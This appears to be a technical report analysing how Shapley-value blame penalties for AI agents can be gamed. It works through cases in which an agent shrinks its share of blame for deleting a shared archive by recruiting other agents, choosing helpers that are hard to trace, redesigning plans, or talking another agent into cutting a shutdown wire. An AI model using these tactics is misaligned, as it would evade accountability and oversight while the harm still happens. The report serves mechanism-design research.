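# Recruiting others to share a fixed total of blame: how it works under Shapley-value attribution and what would stop it

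## The question and the terms needed to follow it

When several agents cause a harm together, someone often has to decide how much of it to attribute to each. Courts do this when they divide damages, and computer scientists have begun to do it for groups of AI agents. One family of formal rules fixes the total blame for the harm and divides it among everyone who contributed. The best-known of these rules uses the Shapley value, a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation. If the total stays the same and another contributor takes a share, someone else's share has to shrink, so an agent penalized for its own share may do better by bringing others into the plan.

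Take an AI agent, A, with the access it needs to delete a shared archive. If A deletes the archive alone, it bears all the blame. Call that total 1. Now suppose that A first approaches B, another agent with access of its own, and B agrees to send the delete command too, though either command would have been enough. Under the Shapley value A's share may now be one half, and the archive is just as lost. A could go on to approach C. In what follows A is the recruiter, and B and C are recruits, who make their own choices. (An agent that splits itself into copies raises a different problem, one about identity, because the copies only look like several decision-makers.)

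### Why penalise a share of the blame

A designer could penalize A whenever the archive disappears, whoever deleted it. A would then gain nothing by recruiting others, because its penalty would be the same whether or not they joined in. But A would also be penalized for deletions it had no part in, which would give it a reason to prevent them, for example by locking out B and C or blocking an administrator who has every right to clear old files. That may be tolerable for one archive, but an agent with wide access would have a standing reason to control what everyone else does, which is close to what the designer feared in the first place.

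A penalty on A's own share avoids this. If B deletes the archive unprompted, A contributed nothing and pays nothing. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, give their agents a utility of this form:

$$u_i = \text{expected reward}_i - \lambda \cdot (\text{agent } i\text{'s own degree of responsibility})$$

The degree of responsibility is a Shapley value, and λ sets how heavily it weighs against reward. The paper then computes Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. The set of agents is fixed from the start, so agents cannot recruit others. Outside the model they may well be able to, and anything that lowers A's share of responsibility lowers A's penalty in proportion.

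Dividing credit and blame is also useful for training teams of language-model agents, because one score for the joint result does not show which agents earned it. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using Shapley values to split that score into a reward for each agent. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, treat blame attribution more generally as a way to quantify one agent's responsibility for the outcome of a decision.

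Attributing causal relevance is different, though, from handing out reward and punishment to shape behaviour, as a reader's comment under the forum post *The Shapley share of responsibility* points out. Giving A and B half the blame each is fine if the only aim is to describe a past deletion. It becomes a problem when A knows the rule in advance and can choose how many agents will share the blame.

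### Limits on one's own acts and goals about the world

The same choice comes up in work on shutdown, where researchers want AI agents that let people switch them off. The rule "do not cause a shutdown to fail" can be read as a limit on A's own acts, so A complies as long as it doesn't disable the off switch, whatever B does. The rule can also be read as the goal that shutdowns succeed, in which case A should step in whenever one is at risk of failing.

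Published requirements differ in how close they come to each of these readings. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks for agents that "do not try to prevent shutdown requests", which limits only the agent's own conduct. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly lists things that the agent "must not" do to its shutdown button. An older list by Soares and colleagues, which Thorstad quotes, goes further by including a tendency to repair safety measures when they break and to preserve the programmers' ability to shut the system down as it evolves. These demands come closer to a goal about the world, because a broken button needs repair no matter who broke it.

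Unlike a goal about the world, a limit on one's own acts needs an account of harm done through others. Suppose A never touches the shutdown button but talks B into cutting its wire. The word "try" arguably covers this, since persuading B is one way of trying. But whether A tried is a yes-or-no question that depends on reading A's intentions, and a numerical penalty needs an amount. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) requires, among other things, that an agent ensure corrigibility (roughly, openness to correction and shutdown) in any new agents it creates. That would cover a helper that A built for the purpose, but not B and C, because they already existed and A only had to ask them.

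*Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, contains similar rules that limit acts. Its honesty norms cover only Claude's own assertions, while its harm-avoidance principles govern whether Claude may help somebody else deceive. It generally rates direct harm as worse than harm that comes about through a third party's free actions, so a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. This leniency seems right for the teacher, who had no particular burglary in mind, but it fits a recruiter badly, because a recruiter starts the plan and picks the person. The document also holds behaviour that nobody requested to a higher standard than behaviour on instruction, which works against that leniency when an agent recruits on its own initiative. A designer who wants to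 turn these judgements into a penalty still has to decide how much of B's act to attribute to A.

### The blame game and the Shapley value

One obvious way to measure A's part is to compare the world with A to the world without it. The blog post *Shapley values* (2019) calls this difference an agent's counterfactual impact, and argues that it gives wrong answers when several parties are involved. In the archive case, either agent would have deleted the archive without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero and no one is blamed for a complete loss.

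Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe a larger case of the same failure. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he believes his own choice makes almost no difference, and they all overfish. A measure applied to one fisherman at a time gives each of them blame close to zero. As a group they are plainly to blame, though Friedenberg and Halpern add the condition that they could have coordinated at reasonable cost. They propose assigning blame to groups first, then dividing the blame of the whole group among its members.

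The group step produces a blame game, a function $v$ that gives the amount of harm attributed to each group $S$ of agents. In the archive example, the empty group gets zero. The other values depend on what the designer assumes the agents outside the group will do, so different assumptions can give different games for the same event.

The dividing step uses the Shapley value. For $n$ agents forming the whole group $N$, agent $i$'s share is

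$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to a group $S$ that does not yet contain it. If the agents join one at a time in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$. There are $n!$ possible orders, and in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of them the members of $S$ come first, then $i$, then everybody else. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that $i$ adds over all joining orders. These orders are only a device for averaging and need not match the order in which anyone acted.

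Four properties, usually called axioms, characterise the rule:

- *Efficiency.* The shares add up exactly to the total blame, $v(N)$.
- *Symmetry.* Two agents whose contributions are interchangeable, in that they add the same amount to every group containing neither of them, get equal shares.
- *The dummy property.* An agent that adds nothing to any group gets a share of zero. Such an agent is a dummy, or null player, and an agent that adds something to at least one group is a contributor.
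- *Additivity.* If two blame games over the same agents are added together, each agent's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two.

Additivity lets a designer treat the loss of the archive and, say, a separate leak of passwords as two games and add the results. Adding the numbers in two games is not the same as joining two outcomes with "or". In Mu and Najib's extreme case, an agent can bear responsibility for an outcome, or for its opposite, but nobody bears any for "one or the other happened", because that was certain.

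Efficiency is the most contestable of the four. Some philosophers deny that blame has a fixed total. They hold that A's responsibility depends on A's own relation to the loss and cannot fall merely because B is responsible too. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that the philosopher David Cooper would also seem to reject efficiency, but for a different reason. He compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination and cannot be divided among the ingredients.

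Shapley showed that his value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Friedenberg and Halpern rely on a later result by Young, from 1985, which keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity requires that if an agent adds at least as much to every group in one scenario as in another, its share in the first is at least as large as in the second. The Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies these three axioms. A designer who thinks that A's share is too small must therefore give up an axiom or choose a different $v$.

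### The archive with two agents

Before A approaches B, B has access to the archive but does nothing with it. The blame game is then $v(\{A\}) = 1$, $v(\{B\}) = 0$ and $v(\{A,B\}) = 1$. Once B has agreed to send its own command, B's act would be enough alone, so $v(\{B\})$ rises to 1 and the other values do not change. Two agents can join in two orders, each with weight one half. I calculated the table from the published formula.

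| Joining order | A adds (B idle) | B adds (B idle) | A adds (B recruited) | B adds (B recruited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average, which is the share | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Only the second row changed for A. A adds the whole loss if B is idle, because the archive is still intact, but adds nothing if B has already deleted it.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* claims that an agent earns close to zero credit for duplicating another agent's work, which would make this result surprising. B's command duplicates A's exactly, yet B's share is one half. The claim is true of what a duplicate adds to a group that already contains the original, but the Shapley value also counts the orders in which the duplicate comes first. In those orders B gains the half that A loses.

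Involving another person does not always lower someone's share of the blame. Mu and Najib describe two cars that crash at a snowy junction after neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The group values are therefore 1 for both cars together, 0.6 for the first alone, 0.2 for the second alone and 0.12 for neither, since even two braking cars might slide into each other. The shares are 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second, which sum to 0.88 rather than 1 because only the avoidable part of the risk is divided. If the second car had braked, the first car's share would have been 0.48 (own calculation from the same definitions). The second driver's recklessness therefore raises the first car's share, but it also raises the chance of a crash from 0.6 to 1, which leaves more blame to divide. In the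 archive case, A alone was enough to lose the whole archive, so B's help adds no further loss.

### What the axioms leave open

In the archive case, efficiency requires only that $\varphi_A + \varphi_B = 1$. A split of 1 and 0 satisfies this, as does a half each, or 0 and 1. Efficiency therefore guarantees that all the blame is assigned, which is an improvement on counterfactual impact, but it does not guarantee that A bears any of it.

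The dummy property stops A from lowering its share by adding bystanders to the plan, or by getting the agreement of an agent that has no access and does nothing to help. Such a recruit adds zero to every group, so its share is zero and A's share stays at 1. The property no longer applies if the recruit adds something to even one group. B adds nothing once A is present, but it adds the whole loss to the empty group, so it counts as a contributor.

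Once a recruit contributes, neither property sets a minimum for A's share. Symmetry does not set one either. After B agrees, A and B are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency together reduce A's share to one half, and they reduce it further if C joins in the same position. Additivity relates games that are added together over the same agents, but A is choosing between two alternative games, one in which it acts alone and one in which it has recruits. To remove the gain from recruiting, a rule would have to guarantee that A's share with recruits is at least as large as its share without them, and none of the four axioms guarantees this.

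## Writing the harm down as a game

The axioms apply only after somebody has written down $v$, and most of the room for disagreement is in that step. Two investigators can agree on every fact about the lost archive, yet one can give A a share of 1 and the other a share of one half. They may have listed different players, made different assumptions about what agents outside a group would do, or started from different amounts of blame.

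### Who counts as a player

Friedenberg and Halpern count only agents that have an action to choose as players, and each agent chooses exactly one. Everything else, such as the weather, is a background condition. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, let agents move several times and add a random mover called Nature, which affects the outcome but never bears any responsibility. In their account, a player bears responsibility only if it can act intentionally, its acts have a causal link to the outcome, and it had an alternative. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, divide responsibility for road crashes that they recreated in a driving simulator. In one crash, a car hits a pedestrian who is standing still, and only the two cars on the road are players.

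Listing too many agents usually does little harm, because a dummy gets zero and the other shares don't change. Leaving out a contributor matters much more. Suppose an investigator cannot identify B and treats B's command as a fact about the environment, like a power cut. Then the archive would have disappeared whatever A did, so A, the only player left, gets zero. If the investigator instead treats B's command as a result of A's request, A gets 1. A recruiter therefore has some reason to prefer helpers that are hard to trace.

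Designers may also drop players to save computing time. An exact Shapley share needs the value of every group, and each extra agent doubles the number of groups. Niu and colleagues propose keeping only those agents who, by changing their own action alone, could have lowered the probability of the accident by some minimum amount. This works for many crashes, but it would remove both A and B, since neither could have saved the archive by holding back by itself. The shortcut therefore fails in the same way as counterfactual impact, giving A no blame instead of half.

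### The baseline

To calculate the value of A alone, we have to assume something about what B was doing. Mu and Najib assume that the members of a group follow the strategies they actually followed, while everyone outside the group does whatever makes the harm least likely. They justify this by treating the outcome as something the agents would, in retrospect, have preferred to avoid. A group's value is then the risk its conduct imposes even when everyone else tries to prevent the harm. The archive game has used this baseline so far, which is why $v(\{B\})$ rose to 1 once B had agreed.

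The shares of 0.64 and 0.24 for the two cars at the snowy junction follow from this baseline. The first car adds 0.48 to the probability of a crash if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second. The second car adds 0.08 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second. Each car's share is the average of its two figures. The first car bears more because it had a better chance of stopping if it braked, 0.8 against 0.4.

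Friedenberg and Halpern instead measure how much a group could have lowered the probability of the harm by coordinating on something else. After B joins the plan, neither A nor B could have lowered it alone, so each has a value of 0, and the pair has a value of 1. In the earlier game, every non-empty group has a value of 1, yet the Shapley value gives A and B one half each in both games.

If coordination is free and outsiders behave as they actually did, the risk a group could have prevented equals the total risk minus the risk its outsiders impose on their own. Game theorists call the games of imposed and preventable harm duals because they are related in this way. An agent's contribution in one game, for a given joining order, equals its contribution in the other for the reversed order, so its average over all orders, the Shapley value, is the same in both. A designer can therefore use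 whichever game is easier, as long as coordination costs are left out.

Other baselines do change the answer. Baier and colleagues define three, and in each of them a group either is or isn't responsible:

- *Causal responsibility* requires that the group could have avoided the outcome while all others kept to their strategies.
- *Strategic responsibility* requires that at some point the group could have made sure of avoiding it, given what its members knew.
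- *Forward responsibility* ignores what anyone actually did and requires a way of avoiding the outcome against anything that others might do.

They illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. When the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullet bears all the causal responsibility. Each marksman bears one tenth of the strategic responsibility, because only the whole squad acting together could have been sure of sparing the prisoner. A recruiter could arrange something similar by sending ten agents a delete command each, only one of which works, and hiding which one it is from the agents and from itself.

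Niu and colleagues split an event into stages. At each stage, the members of a group switch to the safest available action, outsiders repeat what they were seen to do, and everyone acts as safely as possible from the next stage on. The last assumption isolates the effect of each stage, but it makes A's attempt to recruit B look harmless, because B is assumed to act safely afterwards and so to refuse.

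The table gives A's share of the blame for the lost archive under four of these baselines (own calculations from the published definitions). The calculations assume that B has access throughout but deletes the archive only if A asks.

| Baseline | A alone, B idle | B recruited, game starts after the approach | B recruited, game includes the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders do their best to prevent the harm | 1 | ½ | 1 |
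| Outsiders keep to their strategies while the group does its best (causal) | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| The group must be able to prevent the harm whatever outsiders do (forward) | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Outsiders repeat their observed acts, then everyone is safe | 1 | ½ | ½ |

As the last column shows, recruiting B does not reduce A's share of the blame under the first two baselines, provided that the game begins before A speaks to B. B's strategy is then "delete if asked". If A does its best to prevent the harm, it neither asks nor deletes, and B stays idle. B therefore adds nothing to any group and gets zero blame. A's share falls only when the investigator starts the game after A has approached B, with B already committed. An investigator may naturally start there when the evidence consists of two delete commands in a log.

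Starting earlier helps only if the investigator knows what B would have done unasked. If B would have deleted anyway, A's share would return to one half. Baier and colleagues give an example in which shares depend on what people would have done. Three crash victims need help, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. The first helps and the others do not. If the last three would have stood by regardless, each bears one third of the responsibility. If the fourth would have followed the third's example, the third bears two thirds, and the second and fourth bear one sixth each. Influence over someone else's choice raises a share here, as a designer would want for a recruiter, but the increase depends on a claim about a choice nobody observed. A permission rule, under which B's act counts only in groups that also contain A, would build B's dependence on A directly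 into the game.

Forward responsibility also removes A's gain from recruiting B. A's share is one half even when A deletes the archive alone, because B could have deleted it too. But this method assigns B blame just for having access, and A can still lower its share by getting access for an agent that had none.

### The total to be divided

Efficiency fixes the sum of the shares at $v(N)$ for a given game, but recruiting changes the game. Friedenberg and Halpern leave more room for this than the other accounts, because they discount blame by the cost of avoiding the harm. They describe a situation by a probability distribution over the ways events might unfold. Call the actual one $e$, and let $e'$ be one that the group could have brought about by coordinating. The group's blame is

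$$v(S) = \max_{e'} \; \max\bigl(0,\ \Pr\nolimits_{e}(\text{harm}) - \Pr\nolimits_{e'}(\text{harm})\bigr) \cdot \frac{K - \max\bigl(c(S,e') - c(S,e),\, 0\bigr)}{K}$$

The first factor is how much the group could have lowered the probability of the harm. The second reduces blame according to the extra cost, where $c$ is the group's expected cost and the balance parameter $K$ sets how much cost excuses the group. The group's blameworthiness is the highest value across its feasible alternatives.

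For the hundred fishermen, coordinating might mean lobbying for a legal limit on catches, installing sensors, or fining anyone who overfishes. If no two of them speak the same language, all of these options are very difficult, and the whole group's blame is close to zero. If fines were easy to impose and effective, it would be close to 1. Subgroups can have different degrees of blame, since a powerful few might be able to impose fines on everyone. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whether to use the agent's own beliefs and costs or those that society thinks the agent should have had. The choice matters when blame determines a penalty, because an agent may hold beliefs that conveniently reduce its blame.

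Now let A recruit B, C and D, so that four agents each send a command that would be enough alone. Saving the archive would have required all four to hold back. Suppose that arranging this would have cost 6 more than what they did, and that $K$ is 10. The total is

$$v(N) = 1 \cdot \frac{10 - 6}{10} = 0.4$$

Every smaller group has a value of zero, because any one remaining command destroys the archive. The four agents are interchangeable, so they split the total of 0.4 equally and each gets 0.1 (own calculation). If A had acted alone and could have held back at no cost, it would have borne 1. Dividing a fixed total of 1 by four would have left A with 0.25, and the drop in the total to 0.4 removes another 0.15. A larger $K$ weakens the effect. At $K = 100$, the total is 0.94 and A's share is 0.235. A recruiter could also deliberately raise the cost, for instance by choosing helpers that can't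 contact one another.

This discount fails if A alone could have averted the harm at little cost. Friedenberg and Halpern require that a group's blame is never lower than that of any subgroup, because the larger group can do anything the subgroup could have done. If A could have prevented the harm at no cost, say by never approaching the other three, then $v(\{A\}) = 1$ and the total cannot fall below 1, however high the cost of coordination for the four. If prevention would have cost A 2, the total cannot fall below 0.8.

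The result again depends on whether the game includes the act of approaching the others. Because Friedenberg and Halpern allow one action per agent and leave sequences of actions to future work, a modeller would have to treat "approach the others and delete" as a single action. The requirement also protects only the total blame, not A's share. If each of the four could have warned an administrator without giving anything up, every non-empty group would have a value of 1, and A's share would be one quarter.

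The group's total blame and one member's share of it can move in opposite directions. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill everyone agrees should pass. One member who voted no believes that each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, and that each member who joined in applying social pressure would have raised each person's chance by five percentage points. The committee's blame is then about 0.390 and hers about 0.073. If she thinks the pressure would have added only three points per member, the committee's blame falls to 0.317, but hers rises to 0.079. Her share rises because the group could have achieved less by persuasion, so her own vote mattered more. A designer who sees the total fall after recruitment therefore can't tell how much the recruiter gained without calculating the recruiter's share.

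Mu and Najib use no cost discount. Their total is $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$, the probability of the harm as the agents behaved minus the lowest probability they could have reached together. If a car turns left and is certain to arrive late, when turning right would have left a 0.2 chance of lateness, the total is 0.8. The same subtraction gives the 0.88 at the junction. Recruiting cannot shrink this total as long as the harm stays at least as likely as before (own argument from the definition). The first term does not fall, and the second cannot rise because a recruit only adds ways the agents could have prevented the harm.

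Subtracting the lowest reachable risk makes perfect caution the standard, and a designer might prefer a laxer one. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) surveys a continuous version of the Shapley value, the Aumann–Shapley value, which divides the change between two settings of a system's parameters. Zero is not always a natural starting point in such systems, so someone has to choose one. For the two cars, starting from "both always brake" gives 0.88 again, split 0.64 and 0.24. Changing only the standard of normal driving, to "each brakes half the time", lowers the total to 0.52, split 0.36 and 0.16 (own calculation).

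In the three measures that Baier and colleagues define, the total is either 1 or 0. It is 0 if the outcome could not have happened, or if all the players together could not have guaranteed avoiding it. Under forward responsibility, for example, neither car at the snowy junction bears any responsibility, because the cars may collide even if both brake. Likewise, A would bear none for the loss of an archive stored on a disk that might have failed by itself. A designer should not base a penalty on such a measure without first separating deletion from other kinds of loss.

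### Shares that always sum to 1

Niu and colleagues divide each agent's Shapley share by the sum of all the shares. The results, which they call degrees of responsibility, add up to 1 whenever that sum is not zero. In their simulated crashes, the car that hit the pedestrian gets 1 and the car beside it gets 0. In a collision between a car making a U-turn and an oncoming motorcycle, each gets 0.5 and a third vehicle gets 0. The method is meant to rank the agents after an accident, and normalised figures are convenient for that.

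Normalised shares are dangerous as a penalty because normalising removes the information about how much harm there was to divide. When the second driver at the snowy junction also fails to brake, a crash becomes more likely and the first car's share rises from 0.48 to 0.64. After normalisation, the first car's share instead falls from 1 to about 0.73 (own calculation), so the first driver appears less to blame.

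Suppose that A can delete only half of the archive and B only the other half. Without normalisation, A's share is one half whether or not B joins, so A gains nothing by recruiting B. With normalisation, A's share is 1 if it acts alone and one half if B joins, so recruiting B halves A's penalty even though it doubles the damage. Under the ordinary Shapley value, A's gain comes from recruits whose contributions overlap with its own, but under a normalised one, any recruit who contributes to the harm reduces A's share.

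### Agents that weigh responsibility against reward

Mu and Najib use their measure in the utility function quoted earlier. Their method searches for combinations of strategies that satisfy a specified outcome and keeps those that are Nash equilibria. An agent may randomise, but only among actions that give it equal utility. For outcomes of the form "this state is eventually reached" or "this state is always avoided", they argue that a computer can find such an equilibrium using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

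Their numerical example is not safe to build on. Its printed formulas give both cars zero responsibility when neither brakes, where the definition gives 0.64 and 0.24. Recalculated from the definition, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the probabilities that each car brakes, the degrees are

$$D_1 = (1 - x_1)(0.64 - 0.16\,x_2), \qquad D_2 = (1 - x_2)(0.24 - 0.16\,x_1)$$

Suppose not braking saves either driver time worth 3, the weight on responsibility, $\lambda$, is 10, and we ignore the cost of the crash itself. For the first car, not braking brings a penalty of 6.4 if the other car does not brake and 4.8 if it does. Both exceed 3, so the first car, which has the better chance of stopping, brakes. For the second car the penalties are 2.4 and 0.8, so it doesn't brake. This is the only equilibrium, and the probability of a crash is 0.2. The penalty therefore changes behaviour, but not that of an agent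 whose own share is small.

Neither driver in this equilibrium can recruit a third, because the list of agents is fixed. A modeller could include B from the start and give A an extra action, "approach B". A's share would then stay at 1 if B acts only when asked, as in the last column of the table. The equilibrium check would still hold B's strategy fixed while varying A's, so it would not by itself show whether A and B could both gain by agreeing on a new plan.

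### Comparing shares from different games

Baier and colleagues would object to comparing A's share when alone with its share when B is included. Their value measures players against one another within a single game, and they write that it is "not intended to be compared" across types of responsibility, courses of play or models. In a later survey, Baier and colleagues add that the specific number may have no meaning of its own, though it can still rank events by causal relevance. If so, a fall from 1 to one half does not show that A has become less responsible, because the two shares come from different games.

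This seems right as a point about meaning. A's one half under forward responsibility measures its power over the archive, and its one half under causal responsibility measures what it did with that power. There is no reason to treat them as equal amounts of the same thing.

But the share can affect what A does even if the number means nothing. If the penalty is 10 times the share, A's penalty is 10 for deleting the archive alone and 5 for deleting it with B, and an agent that maximises its utility will compare the two whether or not the comparison is legitimate. The designer already made that comparison by attaching a penalty to the share. So the objection is more a reason not to use the Shapley value as a penalty without further work than an answer to the worry about recruiting. At a minimum, the designer has to keep the baseline, the starting moment and the treatment of the total the same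 across everything A might do, including plans with more participants. That is hard to do in advance, because A may approach an agent that nobody thought to list, and the approach may leave no record.

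## Calculating what recruiting saves the recruiter

The blame a recruit saves A equals A's share without the recruit minus A's share with the recruit. The games below use Mu and Najib's baseline, in which outsiders do their best to prevent the harm, and start after the recruits have agreed to act. The archive is lost with or without the recruit, so the total blame is always 1. Shares without a cited source are this report's own calculations from the published formula.

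In these all-or-nothing games, a group either can delete the archive or can't. In any joining order, exactly one agent, called *pivotal*, turns a group that can't into one that can. A's Shapley value is the fraction of joining orders in which A is pivotal. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) studies this special case under its political science name, the Shapley–Shubik power index, which measures the voting power of committee members.

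### Recruits in identical positions

Recruiting someone without access to the archive does not reduce A's share of the blame. Such a recruit is a dummy, and *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) notes that removing a dummy leaves everyone else's share unchanged.

Now let A sign up $k$ recruits, each of whom sends a command that would be enough alone. In this either-suffices plan, whoever joins first is pivotal. A comes first in one order out of every $k+1$, so its share is

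$$\varphi_A = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The first recruit saves A one half, the second saves another sixth and the third a twelfth. In general, the $k$-th recruit saves $1/(k(k+1))$. Any number of such recruits can save A at most 1 in total, so the first provides half of the possible saving, and a cap on the number of recruits would do little unless it were zero. *Shapley values* gives an example in which ten people each replicate the language model GPT-2 and release it. The first release does all the damage, but each person bears one tenth of it.

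A could instead make the deletion require everybody, for example by splitting the archive's password into $k+1$ parts. In this all-needed plan, whoever joins last is pivotal. A comes last as often as it comes first, so its share is again $1/(k+1)$.

Efficiency and symmetry already force this equality, because all the agents are interchangeable in both plans. There is also a more general reason, which covers plans with unequal roles. The games of imposed and preventable harm were duals of each other, and every game $v$ has a dual, defined by

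$$d_v(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$$

In the dual of an all-or-nothing game, a group has the value 1 if it can block the plan, meaning that the remaining agents can't cause the harm without it. If any one agent can delete the archive alone, the deletion is blocked only when every agent holds back. The dual of the either-suffices plan is therefore the all-needed plan, as Abe proves. As with imposed and preventable harm, the Shapley value gives each agent the same share in both games, a property called *self-duality*.

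The Shapley value is the same for both plans, which is awkward for anyone who thinks they differ morally. With a split password, B could have saved the archive by refusing, but with two independent commands it could not. Each agent's counterfactual impact would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A penalty based on the Shapley value gives A no reason to prefer the plan that one refusal could stop, so if A wants the archive deleted, it will choose the two independent commands.

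### Redesigning the plan

A can recruit B in two ways. A can add B to an otherwise unchanged plan, so that every group of original agents can still cause as much harm as before. Or A can redesign the plan, as when it splits the password and can no longer delete the archive by itself. Redesigning the plan gives A more ways to lower its share of the blame, some of which take it below an equal share.

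Suppose that any deletion needs a key held by B, and that either A or C can then send the command. There are six joining orders:

| Joining order | Pivotal agent | What makes that agent pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | adds the key to A's command |
| A, C, B | B | adds the key to two commands |
| B, A, C | A | adds a command to the key |
| B, C, A | C | adds a command to the key |
| C, A, B | B | adds the key to two commands |
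| C, B, A | B | adds the key to C's command |

The shares are 1/6 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/6 for C. A's share is half the 1/3 it would have had under an equal split, because A made B indispensable and itself replaceable.

*Shapley values* has a hiring example with the same structure, in which an organisation has one job to fill and several applicants who could do it. With $m$ applicants, the organisation's share is $m/(m+1)$ and each applicant's is $1/(m(m+1))$. The post's figures for seven applicants, 85.71 and 2.38 out of 100, are actually those for six, and the correct figures are 87.5 and 1.79. If A is one of nine agents who could send the command and a tenth agent holds the key, A's share is 1/90, compared with 1/10 in a plan where all ten have the same role.

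Listing orders becomes hopeless with ten agents, who can join in 3,628,800 ways. A quicker method uses two standard facts that *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) sets out. Any game can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of all-needed games, and an all-needed game gives each of its $t$ members a share of $1/t$. Write $u_{AB}$ for the game in which A and B are both needed and nobody else matters. The plan with the key is then

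$$v = u_{AB} + u_{BC} - u_{ABC}$$

where the last term corrects for counting the group of all three twice. A appears in the first and third terms, so its share is ½ − ⅓ = 1/6. B appears in all three and gets ½ + ½ − ⅓ = 2/3. A designer who knows which groups are just large enough to cause the harm can work out everyone's share like this.

With two possible recruits there are eighteen all-or-nothing plans in which the three agents together can delete the archive, no one is able to do it without taking part, and an extra participant never gets in the way. They give A the following shares:

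| Plan | Number of plans | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| A alone suffices, and B and C are dummies | 1 | 1 |
| A is needed with either B or C; or A alone suffices, and so do B and C together | 2 | 2/3 |
| A and one recruit form an either-suffices or an all-needed plan, and the other recruit is a dummy | 4 | 1/2 |
| Any one of the three suffices, or any two, or all three are needed | 3 | 1/3 |
| One recruit is needed with either A or the other recruit; or one recruit alone suffices, and so do A and the other recruit together | 4 | 1/6 |
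| A is a dummy | 4 | 0 |

Abe reports Dubey and colleagues' result that when the same groups become able to cause the harm, each agent's share changes by the same amount, whatever the plan was before. With three agents, making one more pair sufficient raises the share of each of its members by 1/6 and lowers the third agent's by 1/3. In the all-needed plan, each agent's share is 1/3. If B and C become able to delete the archive by themselves, A's share drops to 0. If A and B also become able to, A's share rises to 1/6, and this is the plan with the key.

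A's share thus falls whenever a group that excludes A becomes able to cause the harm, and rises whenever a group that includes A does. This is a bad incentive, because the penalty was meant to discourage the deletion, and A can now reduce its share by making sure the deletion could go ahead without A.

A's share can get very small before it reaches zero. With ten agents, the lowest positive share is 1/1,260, which occurs when any five of A's nine recruits are enough without A, and so are any four, except for one particular set of four that needs A's help. A can also reach zero with just one recruit, by persuading B to send the command and sending none itself. In a game that starts after B has committed, A adds nothing to any group and counts as a bystander.

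Any blame that A sheds falls on someone else. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) examines how agents already in a game can manipulate their shares. In its example, email, search and display advertising divide the credit for sales. If email and search only shift value between themselves, without changing what display adds, their joint share does not increase. In another version, they also reduce what display adds to email by 12, and their joint share rises by 2. For blame, where a smaller share is better, this means that A and B can't reduce their joint share by rearranging the plan between themselves. They have to increase what C contributes. When A and B are the only participants, they always bear 1 between them, so whatever A saves falls on B.

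### Adding one recruit to an unchanged plan

When the plan stays as it was, a single formula gives the recruiter's saving. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ original agents, including A, and let B be the recruit. Put all $n+1$ agents in a random joining order. If A joins before B, B's presence makes no difference to what A adds. If B joins first, let $S$ be the set of original agents who also join before A. Without B, A would have added $v(S \cup \{A\}) - v(S)$. With B already there, it adds $v(S \cup \{A,B\}) - v(S \cup \{B\})$. The agents ahead of A are exactly B and the members of $S$ in $(|S|+1)!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $(n+1)!$ orders. The change in A's share is therefore

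$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{A\}} \frac{(|S|+1)!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{(n+1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{A,B\}) - v(S \cup \{A\}) - v(S \cup \{B\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what A and B jointly add to $S$, minus the sum of what each would add without the other. Given $S$, A and B are substitutes if the bracket is negative and complements if it is positive. A gains from recruiting B when the two are substitutes on average, with each $S$ weighted by the factor in front of the bracket.

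Applying the formula to four cases gives the following results. Each case has just one group $S$ with a bracket other than zero.

| Original plan | Recruit | Group $S$ | Bracket | Weight | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone suffices | B, who also suffices alone | empty | −1 | 1/2 | 1 → 1/2 |
| A or B suffices | C, who also suffices alone | empty | −1 | 1/6 | 1/2 → 1/3 |
| A and B are both needed | C, who can replace A | B | −1 | 1/3 | 1/2 → 1/6 |
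| C suffices, A is a dummy | B, who suffices together with A | empty | +1 | 1/6 | 0 → 1/6 |

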